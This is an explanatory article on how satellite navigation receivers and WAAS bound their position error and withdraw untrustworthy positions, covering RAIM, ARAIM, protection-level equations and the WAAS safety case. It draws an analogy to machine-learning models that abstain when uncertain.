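# Satellite navigation integrity monitoring as a template for AI systems that know when to abstain

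## What do integrity and abstention mean?

In satellite navigation, integrity is the trust that a user can place in a computed position. It includes the system's ability to warn the user in time when the position is unfit for use. In aviation, a receiver on the aircraft computes a bound on its position error and withdraws the position when the bound grows too large or the satellite signals disagree. Machine learning has a related practice called abstention, in which a model withholds an answer that is too likely to be wrong.

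An aircraft descending through cloud towards a runway depends on a decision about whether to keep using its computed position. The pilots cannot see the ground, and the satellite receiver supplies the height and sideways position that keep the aircraft on its path. The computed position has some error, which nothing on board can measure because that would require knowing the true position. Yan, Song and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Integrity and Credibility in Navigation* that the decision to keep using a position has to rest on indirect evidence: models of how errors usually behave, a list of possible faults with their probabilities, and the degree to which the measurements agree.

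### Positions from satellite ranges

Each navigation satellite broadcasts the time and a description of its orbit. A receiver compares the time of transmission with the time of arrival, multiplies the difference by the speed of light and obtains a range. One range places the receiver somewhere on a sphere around the satellite. Three ranges would settle the position if the receiver's clock agreed perfectly with the satellites' clocks, which it never does, and one microsecond of clock error shifts every range by about 300 metres. The shift is the same for all satellites at a given moment, so the receiver can solve for it along with the position. Penn State's *The Navigation Solution* counts the unknowns as three coordinates and the clock error. Four unknowns need four equations, hence four satellites. For satellite *i* the equation is

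ρᵢ = ‖sᵢ − u‖ + c·b + εᵢ

where ρᵢ is the measured range, sᵢ the satellite's position, u the receiver's position, c the speed of light and b the receiver's clock error. The last term, εᵢ, holds everything else that can go wrong, such as drift in the satellite's clock, delay in the upper atmosphere or reflections off nearby buildings.

A receiver can compute its position from four satellites, but it can't check the result. If one range is off by a kilometre, the equations will generally still have a solution, but the position will be wrong. With a fifth satellite, the receiver can usually detect a faulty range, because correct ranges must all agree on a single position and clock error, apart from noise. A receiver typically has seven to twelve satellites in view, so it has extra ranges to use for checking.

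Receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM), which dates from the late 1980s, uses that redundancy. *GPS Receiver Autonomous Integrity Monitoring*, a US government report written before GPS had its full set of satellites, found that the method was effective when the satellites were well placed in the sky, but that there would be gaps of a few minutes when they were not. Because orbits are predictable, so were the gaps, and a crew relying on RAIM alone could plan around them.

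### Four requirements and one approach

*Satellite Based Augmentation Systems (SBAS)*, a textbook chapter on ground networks that monitor GPS and broadcast corrections, describes four criteria for judging navigation systems in aviation. Accuracy is a statistical measure of how close the computed positions are to the true ones. Integrity requires a bound on the error at any given time, and a warning within a set time if the system can no longer assure that bound. Continuity is the probability that a service available at the start of an operation stays available until the end, and availability is the share of time that crews may use the service. Designers prioritize integrity over the other three.

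Accuracy and integrity, which people often confuse, differ in how far into the tail of the error distribution they are measured, according to Navipedia's *Integrity* (2011), an article in the European Space Agency's online encyclopedia of satellite navigation. Civil aviation tends to state accuracy at the 95th percentile, and integrity somewhere between 99.999% and 99.9999999%. The US Wide Area Augmentation System (WAAS), whose ground stations monitor GPS across North America, typically keeps vertical errors below 1.2 metres 95% of the time. If the errors followed a bell curve of that width even in the tails, a 35-metre error would be more than fifty standard deviations from the centre, too unlikely to require a warning.

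Errors caused by faults do not follow a bell curve. The SBAS chapter lists five faulty clock or orbit broadcasts by GPS satellites since 2008. One was a sudden clock step equivalent to 20 metres. In two others, the clock drifted by about a metre a minute for roughly an hour. The remaining two were incorrect orbits, one of which produced errors of over 400 metres. Such events barely change an accuracy figure computed over months of data, and integrity monitoring exists to catch them.

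Some operations have stricter requirements than others. The standard example is LPV-200 (localizer performance with vertical guidance), an approach in which satellite guidance brings the aircraft down to 200 feet, about 60 metres, above the runway. *Advanced RAIM*, another textbook chapter, gives its figures. The alert limit, the largest error the operation can tolerate, is 35 metres vertically and 40 metres horizontally. If the error passes either limit, a warning must follow within the time to alert, which is 6 seconds. An error beyond the limit with no warning in that time is called hazardously misleading information. The probability of this happening during the operation is the integrity risk, which must stay below one in five million per approach. A separate accuracy requirement is that 95% of vertical errors must be below 4 metres, which is much tighter than the vertical alert limit.

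The continuity requirement limits how often the system may withdraw. The risk of losing the service, from all causes, must stay within 8 in a million for every 15 seconds. Because the receiver is only one of those causes, some designers have assumed half of the allowance, 4 in a million, for its algorithm. The limit exists because a crew that loses guidance low over the ground has to break off the approach and climb away. The continuity and availability requirements also rule out a receiver that never offers a position, which would satisfy any integrity requirement.

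There remains the difficulty that the receiver cannot compare its true error with the alert limit. It compares a stand-in. The protection level is a bound on the current error, which the receiver computes in real time so that

P(error > protection level, and no alert) ≤ 2 × 10⁻⁷ per approach.

The receiver offers the position only while the protection level is below the alert limit. Any error beyond the alert limit would then also exceed the protection level, and the inequality already caps the probability of that happening without an alert. The calculation of the protection level does not use the alert limit. *Advanced RAIM* describes this as an advantage because alert limits vary between operations. A protection level of 50 metres is too large for an LPV-200 approach but well within the limit for cruising flight.

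### When the bound holds and when it fails

The true error, the protection level and the alert limit can be ordered by size in six ways. The table lists them for the vertical alert limit of 35 metres, using invented errors and protection levels.

| Order, smallest first | Example | Position offered? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error, protection level, alert limit | Error 2 m, bound 20 m | Yes | Safe use |
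| Error, alert limit, protection level | Error 2 m, bound 50 m | No | Needless outage |
| Alert limit, error, protection level | Error 40 m, bound 50 m | No | Justified withdrawal |
| Protection level, error, alert limit | Error 25 m, bound 15 m | Yes | Misleading information: the bound has failed, but the operation can tolerate the error |
| Protection level, alert limit, error | Error 60 m, bound 20 m | Yes | Hazardously misleading information, unless a warning comes within 6 s |
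| Alert limit, protection level, error | Error 60 m, bound 50 m | No | The bound has failed, but the receiver has already withdrawn the position |

In flight, the crew cannot tell apart the three cases in which a position is offered, or the three in which it is not. They cannot tell whether an outage is needless, and unless a separate check raises an alert, they cannot distinguish safe use from the hazardous case. The system's safety therefore depends on how rarely the true error exceeds the protection level.

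Yan and colleagues add a case that the table does not show. The error is small and the position looks safe, but the reported uncertainty is far too low because someone left out a dependence between two sensors. The claim about the error is wrong even though nothing bad has happened at that moment. Integrity can also remain intact when the position is poor, as when accuracy deteriorates, the bound widens with it, and the receiver withdraws the position with a timely warning.

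To find out afterwards how often each case occurred, engineers record data at an antenna whose position they know. They plot the data on a Stanford diagram, with each sample's true error on the horizontal axis and its protection level on the vertical axis, and add lines for the alert limit. The bound held for points above the diagonal and failed for those below it. In a good record, the points lie inside the triangle between the vertical axis, the diagonal and the horizontal alert-limit line. Points just above the diagonal also deserve attention, since the bound only narrowly held there.

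The diagram has no time axis, so a point in the hazardous region might be an error that triggered a warning after three seconds. Navipedia therefore uses "integrity failure" only for an excessive error that lasts longer than the time to alert without an alarm.

Tossaint, Samson and colleagues (2006) pointed out a second weakness in *The Stanford – ESA Integrity Diagram*. The usual plot uses all satellites in view, so well-bounded ranges from most satellites can hide a badly bounded range from one. A receiver tracking fewer satellites would not have that protection. They recomputed the error and the bound for every possible subset of four or more satellites, about 17 million combinations for one day of data. On one day in the Canary Islands, the ordinary diagram showed no misleading information from a European test signal not approved for safety-critical use, but including the subsets revealed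 a huge number of cases. Europe's operational signal passed the same test at the sites they examined. A clean diagram is therefore evidence about the satellites in use at that place on that day, and even there it can understate the risk.

### Models that may decline to answer

Most machine learning models return an answer to every input, even a strange one. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) describes this as a drawback in fields such as medical diagnosis, where mistakes have serious consequences, and surveys models that can instead reject an input. Such a model combines a predictor, which produces the answer, with a rejector, which determines whether to release it. In a common design, the model abstains when a confidence score falls below a threshold, and a human expert may then take over the case.

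Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish two reasons for a model to reject an input. The first is ambiguity, when the available information does not determine the answer or the type of model is too simple to capture the pattern. More training data will fix neither problem. The second is novelty, when the input differs greatly from anything in the training data, perhaps because a sensor has broken or the world has changed since training.

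The reject option is older than GPS. *Active learning algorithm through the lens of rejection arguments* (2022) traces it in classification to Chow's work of 1957, which he followed in 1970 with a general account of the tradeoff between errors and rejections. *Selective Time Series Forecasting via Metalearning* (2026) summarizes Chow's rule as answering with the most probable class only when confidence in it is high enough. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer, 0 for a right answer and *d* for an abstention. An answer with probability *p* of being right has an average penalty of 1 − *p*, so answering is better than abstaining whenever *p* is greater than 1 − *d*. If the penalty for abstaining is a tenth of the penalty for an error, the threshold is 90%. The rule assumes that *p* is correct. A model whose "90%" answers were right six times in ten would answer far too often, and applying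 the rule would not reveal the problem.

The answer rate, which many papers call coverage, is the share of questions that the model answers, and the error rate is the share of those answers that are wrong. Raising the confidence threshold lowers the answer rate. It also lowers the error rate, provided that the confidence score tends to be higher for correct answers than for wrong ones. If the score were unrelated to correctness, a higher threshold would remove correct and wrong answers in equal proportion, leaving the error rate unchanged.

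OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. o4-mini abstained on 1% of the questions, answered 24% correctly and got 75% wrong. A later model, gpt-5-thinking-mini, abstained on 52%, answered 22% correctly and got 26% wrong. If only correct answers count, o4-mini scores slightly higher, though it made almost three times as many mistakes. Because these are different models, the comparison does not isolate the effect of a threshold. It also makes gpt-5-thinking-mini look slightly more reliable than it was, since the model still got 26 of every 48 questions it attempted wrong, an error rate of 54%.

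Newer models do much better, but the trade-off is still visible among them. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, an October 2026 test of factual recall, subtracts wrong answers from right ones and does not penalize refusals. Claude Fable 5.1 had the most right answers, 68%, and a net score of 46, which implies about 22% wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon had the best net score, 54, and its published figures imply roughly 59% right and 5% wrong. Per hundred questions, Gemini gave about nine fewer right answers than Claude and about seventeen fewer wrong ones. Among Gemini's answers that were plainly right or wrong, about one in fourteen was wrong. That rate is hundreds of thousands of times the integrity risk allowed on an LPV-200 approach, although the test leaves out questions that models find easy, and a wrong answer on it endangers nobody.

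Protection levels and confidence scores also differ in what they are based on. A protection level is calculated from a stated list of faults and a known equation linking each range to the same four unknowns. A confidence score has no guaranteed meaning until someone tests it against labelled cases. Conformal prediction, a statistical method, uses such cases to turn scores into sets of answers with a stated chance of containing the truth. *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation* (2026) already applies RAIM and its bounds to camera-based landing, with points in the image in place of satellites. Camera-based landing still relies on geometry, though, and a language model answering a question about someone's date of birth has no such equation. It is an open question which parts of the navigation method depend on satellites and geometry and which could be used for a language model.

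## How does a receiver detect a faulty satellite and bound its own error?

A receiver looks for faults by checking whether its measurements agree. If they do, it calculates how large its position error could still be. *Advanced RAIM* begins with a case where both steps are easier to follow because the unknown is a single number instead of a position.

Two instruments measure the same quantity x. Each reading equals x plus random noise, which follows a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) with a standard deviation of 1. One instrument reads 0 and the other reads 10. If both are healthy, the best estimate is the average, 5. But healthy instruments would almost never disagree by that much. The difference between two such readings has a standard deviation of √2, so a natural test statistic is

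t = (10 − 0) / √2 ≈ 7.07

Noise alone would produce a value at least that far from zero about 1.5 times in a trillion. A fault is a much more likely explanation, provided faults happen more often than that. The test doesn't require knowing x, because subtracting one reading from the other cancels it.

You can't tell from two readings which instrument is at fault, though, and if both were wrong by the same amount, their difference would look normal. A lower threshold on t catches smaller faults but sets off more false alerts, each of which interrupts the service.

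### From two readings to many satellites

The equation that links a range to the receiver's position is curved, but over short distances a straight line approximates it well. The receiver starts from a rough guess of its position, predicts the range to each satellite and subtracts the prediction from the measurement. The differences then obey

y = Gx + n

where y lists the differences, one per satellite, and x holds the corrections to the three coordinates and the clock. Each row of G contains the direction to one satellite and a 1 for the clock, and n is the noise. (With a second constellation, such as Europe's Galileo, x gains a second clock term.) The receiver estimates x by weighted least squares, which gives noisier ranges less weight:

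x̂ = (GᵀWG)⁻¹GᵀW y

Here W is the inverse of the noise covariance. The estimate is a weighted sum of the measurements, so if the noise is Gaussian, the position error is Gaussian too. The receiver can compute the standard deviation of that error from G and W before it uses y.

The oldest form of RAIM tests the residuals, r = y − Gx̂, the parts of the measurements that the solution does not explain. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental-Smoothing-Based ARAIM Protection Levels*, trace it to Parkinson and Axelrad and to Brown. The receiver computes the weighted sum of squared residuals, q = rᵀWr. Without a fault, q follows a chi-squared distribution, the distribution of a sum of squared standard Gaussian variables. The number of squares in that sum, called the degrees of freedom, is the number of measurements minus the number of unknowns. The receiver raises an alert when q exceeds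 a threshold that healthy measurements would rarely reach.

For the readings 0 and 10, the residuals are −5 and 5, so q is 50, which is 7.07 squared. With one degree of freedom, the residual test and the test on t are the same. Four satellites leave no degrees of freedom, so the residuals are always zero.

The statistic q measures overall disagreement among the ranges, but pilots need a bound on their height error in metres. A satellite with a strong influence on the computed height pulls the solution towards its own range, so a fault in that satellite can cause a large height error while leaving only small residuals.

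Solution separation measures disagreement directly as a difference in position. For each fault k on its list, the receiver computes a second solution, x̂ₖ, without any satellites that fault would affect, and compares it with the full solution, x̂. If fault k is present, it shifts x̂ but not x̂ₖ, so the difference between them grows. In the example with two readings, the full solution is 5 and the solutions that leave one reading out are 10 and 0. Each separation is 5, and dividing it by its standard deviation of 0.707 again gives 7.07. *Advanced RAIM* notes that when only one fault is possible, this test gives the lowest integrity risk of any test with the same false-alert rate.

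### Setting the threshold

The separation is never exactly zero, even when all satellites are healthy, so each fault k on the list needs a threshold Tₖ, which is derived from the continuity requirement. Let σₛₛ,ₖ be the standard deviation of the separation when nothing is wrong, and let Q(u) be the probability that a standard Gaussian variable exceeds u. The chance that healthy measurements fail test k, in either direction, is 2Q(Tₖ/σₛₛ,ₖ).

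With K tests, the chance that at least one fails is no greater than the sum of the separate chances. If the designers allow a total false-alert probability P_FA and give each test an equal share, then 2Q(Tₖ/σₛₛ,ₖ) = P_FA/K, and so

Tₖ = σₛₛ,ₖ · Q⁻¹(P_FA / 2K)

This expression sets the threshold from the rate of false alerts the crew can tolerate, not from the size of a dangerous fault. The protection level therefore has to be large enough to cover position errors from faults the test misses.

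### The protection level equation

Suppose fault k is present but the test has passed. The full solution is then within Tₖ of x̂ₖ. Because x̂ₖ doesn't use the faulty satellite, its error is ordinary noise, with a known standard deviation σₖ. For the full solution to be wrong by more than some distance VPL (the vertical protection level), x̂ₖ must be wrong by more than VPL − Tₖ, which has probability Q((VPL − Tₖ)/σₖ).

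The argument holds for a fault of any size. The receiver therefore needs no estimate of how large a satellite's error might be, only of how often faults occur. Multiplying each term by the fault's probability pₖ, summing over the list and adding the case with no fault gives the equation that *Advanced RAIM* calls perhaps the most important in the chapter:

2Q(VPL/σ₀) + Σ pₖ Q((VPL − Tₖ)/σₖ) = P_HMI

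The first term is the chance that noise alone puts the full solution, with standard deviation σ₀, off by more than the protection level in either direction. The sum covers undetected faults. Its terms have no factor of 2 because a fault pushes the position one way, and the first term already allows for an error in the opposite direction. P_HMI on the right is the permitted probability of hazardously misleading information.

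VPL appears inside every term, so the equation can't be rearranged to isolate it. The receiver tries a value, checks whether the left side is too large or too small, halves the search interval, and repeats until the answer is close enough. If any separation exceeds its threshold, the protection level is infinite and the receiver withdraws the position, unless it can find a consistent set of satellites.

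### A worked example

In a simple example, a receiver has five measurements of one unknown, each with 1 metre of noise. Each measurement has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being faulty, the false-alert budget is 4 in a million, and P_HMI is 1 in 10 million.

The average of all five has a standard deviation of σ₀ = 1/√5 = 0.447 m. Leaving one out gives σₖ = 1/√4 = 0.5 m. For least squares, the variance of the separation between the two averages is the difference between their variances, 0.25 − 0.20 = 0.05, so σₛₛ,ₖ is 0.224 m. Splitting the false-alert budget equally across five two-sided tests leaves 4 × 10⁻⁷ for each tail, which corresponds to 4.94 standard deviations. The threshold is therefore 4.94 × 0.224 ≈ 1.10 m.

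The protection level that solves the equation is 2.56 m. With no fault, 2.56/0.447 is 5.72, and the risk, 2Q(5.72), is about 1.0 × 10⁻⁸. With a fault, (2.56 − 1.10)/0.5 is 2.91, and Q(2.91) is about 0.0018, so the five possible faults, each with probability 10⁻⁵, together contribute 9.0 × 10⁻⁸. The total is 10⁻⁷, as required. Undetected faults account for nine-tenths of the permitted risk, although only one approach in 20,000 would have a fault.

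| Case | Threshold | Bound if faults were impossible | Protection level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five measurements, fault probability 10⁻⁵ | 1.10 m | 2.38 m | 2.56 m |
| Five measurements, fault probability 10⁻³ | 1.10 m | 2.38 m | 3.16 m |
| Two measurements, fault probability 10⁻⁵ | 3.36 m | 3.77 m | 5.94 m |

Making faults a hundred times more common adds only 0.6 m to the bound. Losing three of the five measurements adds 3.4 m, because each fault then shifts the average more and fewer measurements remain to check it against. Redundancy therefore affects the bound more here than the reliability of any one source does.

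The permitted false-alert rate has a weaker effect on the protection level. Allowing a thousand times as many false alerts would lower the threshold to 0.75 m, but would lower the protection level only from 2.56 to 2.40 m. The protection level could never fall below 2.38 m, because at that point noise alone accounts for all the permitted risk.

With the same numbers, the bound also has to cover faults that the test misses. An error of b metres in one of the five measurements moves both the average and the separation by b/5. A 20-metre fault shifts both by 4 m, far beyond the threshold, so the receiver is practically certain to catch it. A 3-metre fault shifts them by 0.6 m, and the test misses it about 99 times in 100, but it does little harm. The worst size is about 6.6 m. The test catches such a fault roughly five times in six, but when it doesn't, the average is off by about 1.3 m and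 noise is more likely to push it past 2.56 m.

For that worst fault, the probability of an undetected error beyond the protection level is about 0.0005, but the equation is deliberately loose and allows 0.0018. A receiver could compute the exact worst case, but *Advanced RAIM* points out that this calculation assumes that the position error and the test statistic are independent, which is hard to guarantee when real errors are not quite Gaussian.

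### Excluding the suspect satellite

After an alert, a receiver can keep navigating if it finds a set of satellites that agree and drops the rest. For RAIM with GPS alone, Garmin's *What Is RAIM and How Does It Affect Approach Operations?* says this takes at least six satellites, one more than detection needs.

A simple method is to remove the satellite with the largest normalized residual and test again. Hu and colleagues use it as a first filter for road vehicles, but warn that it can remove the wrong satellite when buildings corrupt several signals at once. The receiver would then keep using the bad range and discard a good one that might have helped reveal the error.

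The reference algorithm from the WG-C Advanced RAIM Technical Subgroup (2019), a joint EU–US body, accounts for the risk of a wrong exclusion. After a failed test, the receiver finds the subset of satellites with the smallest chi-squared statistic and runs the full set of separation tests on it. If the subset passes, the receiver calculates a new protection level for it. Any exclusion could be wrong, so designers must divide the integrity budget among all the possible exclusions before seeing any measurements.

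This raises the bound even on flights where nothing goes wrong. In the example with five measurements, the receiver has six options, since it can keep all five or drop any one of them. If each option gets a sixth of the budget, the protection level with all five rises from 2.56 to 2.81 m. After an exclusion, the protection level with the remaining four is 3.34 m.

Whether exclusion is worth this depends on how long the operation lasts. The subgroup assumes 30 satellites, each with a fault rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour, and two constellations, each with a rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour. The chance that some fault begins during any 15 seconds is about 2 in a million, which is within the continuity allowance of 8 in a million for an approach, so the receiver can simply raise an alert. Over an hour of cruising flight, the chance is 1 in 2,000. Continuity requirements for horizontal guidance range from 1 in 10,000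 to 1 in 100 million per hour, so exclusion is unavoidable. Adding satellites improves the checks but also makes it more likely that a fault will interrupt the flight.

Exclusion also requires more tests. With n satellites, there are n ways to leave one out, and each remaining group needs its own tests, for a total of up to n². Dividing the false-alert budget among all of them would raise the thresholds. Joerger, Racelis and colleagues, in *Continuity and Availability Evaluation in Horizontal ARAIM* (2021), proved that dividing it by n is enough, because only the worst exclusion candidate needs to be considered. They also account for repeated testing by counting 360 effectively independent tests per hour. In the example, accounting for this repetition would raise the threshold from 1.10 to about 1.34 m.

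### Where the receiver gets its probabilities

The original RAIM used fixed assumptions about GPS performance and fault rates, according to the WG-C Advanced RAIM Technical Subgroup's *ARAIM milestone 2 report* (2015). It also protected against only one faulty satellite at a time. Neither suits a receiver that uses several constellations, some of them new, with up to thirty satellites in view. Advanced RAIM (ARAIM) instead takes its figures from an Integrity Support Message, which specialists on the ground prepare and the satellites broadcast. The table shows the message's contents, with values from a numerical example by the subgroup.

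| Parameter | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| σ_URA | Cautious standard deviation of a satellite's clock and orbit error, for the integrity calculation | 0.75 m |
| σ_URE | Realistic standard deviation of the same error, for accuracy and false alerts | 0.50 m |
| b_nom | Largest constant bias in a healthy satellite's range | 0.5 m |
| P_sat | Probability that a given satellite is faulty | 10⁻⁵ per approach |
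| P_const | Probability of a fault affecting several satellites of one constellation | 10⁻⁴ per approach |

The receiver adds standard allowances for the atmosphere, signal reflections and its own noise. It doesn't know the sign of any bias, so it assumes that all biases push the position the same way.

The receiver also has to draw up its own list of faults. With ten satellites and two constellations, there are twelve possible fault events and 2¹², or 4,096, combinations of them. The receiver starts with the combinations that have the fewest events and stops when the total probability of the rest is below a threshold, which is 8 × 10⁻⁸ in the reference algorithm. In this example it can stop after the twelve single events, because all the combinations of two or more have a total probability of about 3.5 × 10⁻⁸. The receiver subtracts that probability from its risk budget, as though every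 one of those combinations would cause a dangerous error.

The resulting vertical protection level is 18.3 m, well within the 35 m alert limit. It is much larger than the position's standard deviation of 1.4 m, mainly because one whole constellation could be wrong, leaving five satellites to rely on. In that case, the separation test could miss a shift of 7.3 m, biases could add 2.9 m, and noise in the weaker five-satellite solution accounts for the other 8.1 m.

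Preparing the message takes longer than the receiver's own checks. The FAA's *ARAIM Performance Analysis (PAN) Report #14* uses GPS data since 2008 and Galileo data since 2020 to help set the message's values. The European Space Agency designed Galileo's version so that every satellite broadcasts the message for the whole constellation, and a receiver can get it from any one of them.

ARAIM is still being introduced. ICAO, the UN agency for civil aviation, adopted technical specifications for it in April 2025. In a September 2026 presentation also titled *Advanced RAIM*, Gerhard Berz of Eurocontrol gave target dates of about 2026 for initial horizontal service and about 2030 for vertical guidance. The first service is to use default values based on the constellation operators' minimum commitments, with monthly updates to follow. The aircraft receivers and the facilities that will generate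 the messages for GPS and Galileo were still under development. Most air transport still depends on the older RAIM, using GPS alone.

### Errors with heavy tails

The equation assumes that every error is Gaussian, but real clock and orbit errors have heavier tails, so large errors occur more often than a Gaussian predicts. The usual remedy is an overbound, a simple distribution chosen to be at least as pessimistic as the real one in the tails. A Gaussian wide enough to cover a heavy tail is far too wide in the middle, and it inflates every protection level.

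*Jackknife ARAIM* (Yan, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses a mixture of Gaussian curves that follows the real distribution more closely. It also changes the test so that the receiver leaves out a suspect satellite, predicts that satellite's range from the others and compares the prediction with the measurement. For a single satellite, this gives one number to check instead of three separations (east, north and up).

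The method also handles simultaneous faults. For several days in 2002, a bad correction for the upper atmosphere caused range errors of up to 16 m on multiple GPS satellites. To test for such a fault, the receiver leaves out the whole suspect group, predicts each missing range and adds up the differences between the predicted and measured ranges, weighting each by that satellite's influence on the position. The sum is mathematically equivalent to solution separation. The receiver can't make these predictions when the suspect group is an entire constellation, because no satellites remain to determine that constellation's clock, so the method goes back to solution separation for those faults.

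Yan and colleagues simulated 288 places around the world at 144 times of day, with clock and orbit errors drawn from three years of data. With GPS alone and a Gaussian overbound, the vertical protection level was within 35 m in about 86% of cases. A closer-fitting bound raised this to 95%. Adding Galileo made the Gaussian version worse, leaving it unavailable 46% of the time, because Galileo's errors had particularly heavy tails. The closer-fitting bound kept the service available in more than 92% of cases. The improvement came entirely from the error model, since the jackknife test and solution separation gave the same results when both used Gaussian bounds.

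Even with both constellations, only about 4% of the Earth had an approach service available 99.5% of the time, the level the subgroup uses to judge coverage. The jackknife test cut the median computing time on a laptop from 4.1 to 1.7 seconds with GPS alone, but it took a minute with two constellations, well over the 6-second limit for time to alert. None of the 41,472 simulated cases produced hazardously misleading information, but that is far too few cases to test a rate of one in ten million.

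Earlier studies had found that ordinary ARAIM with GPS and Galileo could support these approaches worldwide. Yan and colleagues attribute their different result to the inputs. One earlier study assumed a standard deviation of 0.96 m for Galileo's clock and orbit errors, much smaller than the bound Yan's group derived from data.

### What the formula takes as given

A protection level is only as reliable as the error distributions used to compute it. If the noise in the example with five measurements were really 1.5 m but the receiver were still set for 1 m, it would still report a protection level of 2.56 m, but the probability of exceeding it would be about 1.4 in 10,000, more than a thousand times the permitted risk. Hu and colleagues found a mild form of this problem in road tests, where ranging errors drifted slowly instead of averaging out. A bound based only on the estimated noise had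 no discernible margin. With their full method, which adds allowances for bias and faults, the error stayed within the bound throughout two drives, though it once reached 96% of it. They treat this result as a consistency check, not validation of the risk budget, because errors that persist from one moment to the next provide few independent samples.

Mistakes in the fault probabilities are less damaging. If faults were a hundred times more common than assumed, the risk allowed for in the equation would rise about ninetyfold. That is still a serious failure, and the receiver cannot detect it because one flight is much too short to measure the rate of such rare events. The probabilities therefore have to come from service records and the operators' commitments.

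The list of faults must also be complete. If all five measurements were wrong by the same 10 m, their average would be wrong by 10 m, and so would every average that left one out. The separations would be zero, and the protection level would still be 2.56 m. An attack with consistent false signals would have the same effect.

The reference algorithm includes a partial safeguard against faults that are not on its list. If every separation test passes but the chi-squared statistic is still too large, the measurements disagree in a way that no listed fault explains. The receiver must then treat its protection level as invalid and may not attempt an exclusion. This catches some unlisted faults, but only those that make the measurements disagree.

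## What supports a claim of one failure in ten million?

A receiver computes its protection level from error distributions and a list of faults, neither of which it can check. In WAAS, engineers on the ground have to justify both. Reference stations at precisely surveyed positions measure the errors in GPS signals. Master stations use those measurements to compute corrections for each satellite and for the upper atmosphere, along with a bound on the error that remains after each correction. The aircraft's receiver combines these bounds with the geometry of its satellites to get a protection level. The actual error is allowed to exceed that level without warning in no more than one approach in ten million, and in December 1999 the developers of WAAS found that they could not rely on the design to meet this limit.

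### The failed test

That month the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began a 60-day stability test of WAAS, but ended it early. Graham Warwick reported for FlightGlobal that WAAS had lost its signal for 100 minutes and that the integrity monitor had raised too many false alarms. The DOT Office of Inspector General's *Observations on FAA's Satellite Navigation Efforts* (2000) reported that the processors that verify the WAAS signal had also failed to detect hazardously misleading information in December, and had missed two more cases by the following summer. Moving the alarm threshold to reduce false alarms would have increased missed detections, and vice versa. The FAA and the contractor, Raytheon, stopped work in early 2000. In Nextgov's *FAA navigation system running late again* (2000), an FAA spokeswoman attributed the trouble partly to the system's architecture as well as its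 software.

WAAS was already late and over budget. FAA's cost estimate had risen from $509 million in 1994 to $2.9 billion in September 1999, though $1.3 billion of the later figure was for satellite services that earlier estimates had left out or counted as operating costs. GAO's *National Airspace System* (2000), a report by Congress's audit office, estimated that FAA might need three or more years and another $200 million to $240 million to demonstrate that WAAS met the integrity requirement. FAA had originally planned to start service in June 1997 and later moved the date to September 2000. It commissioned the system for safety-critical use in July 2003.

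The Inspector General's auditors found disagreement about how to certify WAAS. Some thought sound analysis and simulation would be enough, while others also wanted operational experience. Raytheon's manager for the project, quoted in Route Fifty's *WAAS works well during demonstration* (2000), said that observing the signal could not by itself prove the required integrity.

Ten million approaches of 150 seconds each take about 47 years, and Aviation Today (2002) gives the requirement as no more than one unwarned case in 47 years. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below one in ten million, you need about thirty million independent trials without a failure. At one site, that would take more than 140 years of continuous observation, and any significant change to the design would restart the count.

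### A budget for each threat

Early in 2000, the FAA convened the WAAS Integrity Performance Panel, with members from the agency, NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, Stanford University and several companies, including Raytheon. Walter, Enge and DeCleene (2012), three of those involved, describe how the panel rebuilt the safety case in *Integrity Lessons from the WAAS Integrity Performance Panel*. They considered the lack of threat models the most important omission in the original case.

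A threat model describes a fault or condition that could cause harm, how large the resulting error can be and how likely it is. Together, the models have to cover every reasonable circumstance in which the system might fail to protect its users, including those where GPS is healthy but WAAS itself introduces an error. The table gives some examples from Walter and colleagues.

| Threat | What engineers know about it | How the safety case treats it |
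|---|---|---|
| Distorted satellite signal | It shifts the measured range by an amount that depends on the receiver's design, so a network of identical receivers would not notice | The broadcast bound must cover any distortion the monitors cannot reliably detect |
| Loss of alignment between a signal's code and its carrier wave | By 2012 nobody had seen it on the main civilian GPS signal, but it had occurred on WAAS's own satellites and on a newer GPS signal | It stays on the list, and the bound must cover whatever the monitors could miss |
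| Reflections near a ground station | They can last ten minutes or more and recur daily as the satellites repeat their paths | The bound must allow for their persistence as well as their size |
| Antenna bias | It can reach several tens of centimetres and is fixed for each antenna, so some places may get the same unlucky combination every day | Assume nearly worst-case biases that all push the same way |
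| Uneven delay in the upper atmosphere | It has varied by more than 3 m over a distance of 10 km | Assume the worst disturbance that the available measurements could have missed |

Engineers then give each threat a share of the permitted risk and lay out the shares in a fault tree, a diagram that starts from a loss of integrity and branches into its possible causes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a certain fault arises in one approach in 10,000 and that its share of the risk is one in 100 million. The monitors and bounds together may then fail to contain it at most once in 10,000 occurrences. Thirty thousand simulated faults without a failure would be reasonable evidence of that. Splitting the risk this way replaces a probability that nobody can measure with several that people can at least estimate, provided that the pieces combine as the tree assumes.

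The shares are too small to judge by intuition. Walter and colleagues point out that even someone who flies constantly will experience only tens of thousands of approaches, nearly all in ordinary conditions, so personal experience is little help in judging anything rarer than one in 10,000. Even a fault that occurs only once a century has about a one in 20 million chance of beginning during a given 150-second approach, which is half the entire budget.

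The panel also allowed designers to take credit for a fault's rarity only if the fault is infrequent, unpredictable and unobservable. Storms in the upper atmosphere are certain to happen eventually, so WAAS has to meet its full requirement during them. Designers may count only the sudden onset of a storm as a rare event. Because the requirement applies to each approach, they cannot average the risk in dangerous periods with the risk in quiet ones.

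### Errors too small to detect

The panel rejected the assumption, usual in satellite correction services outside aviation, that everything is healthy until a consistency check fails. Measurements are noisy, so an error can stay just below the monitor's alarm threshold for a long time. The proof of safety has to hold even with such an error present.

A monitor with 1 metre of Gaussian noise and an alarm set at 5 metres will miss a steady 5-metre error half the time. If the fault's share of the allowed risk requires the monitor to miss no more than one case in a thousand, it reliably detects only errors above about 8.1 metres. The broadcast bound must protect users against any smaller error, even when no error is present. WAAS therefore broadcasts bounds about three times as large as its normal errors would justify.

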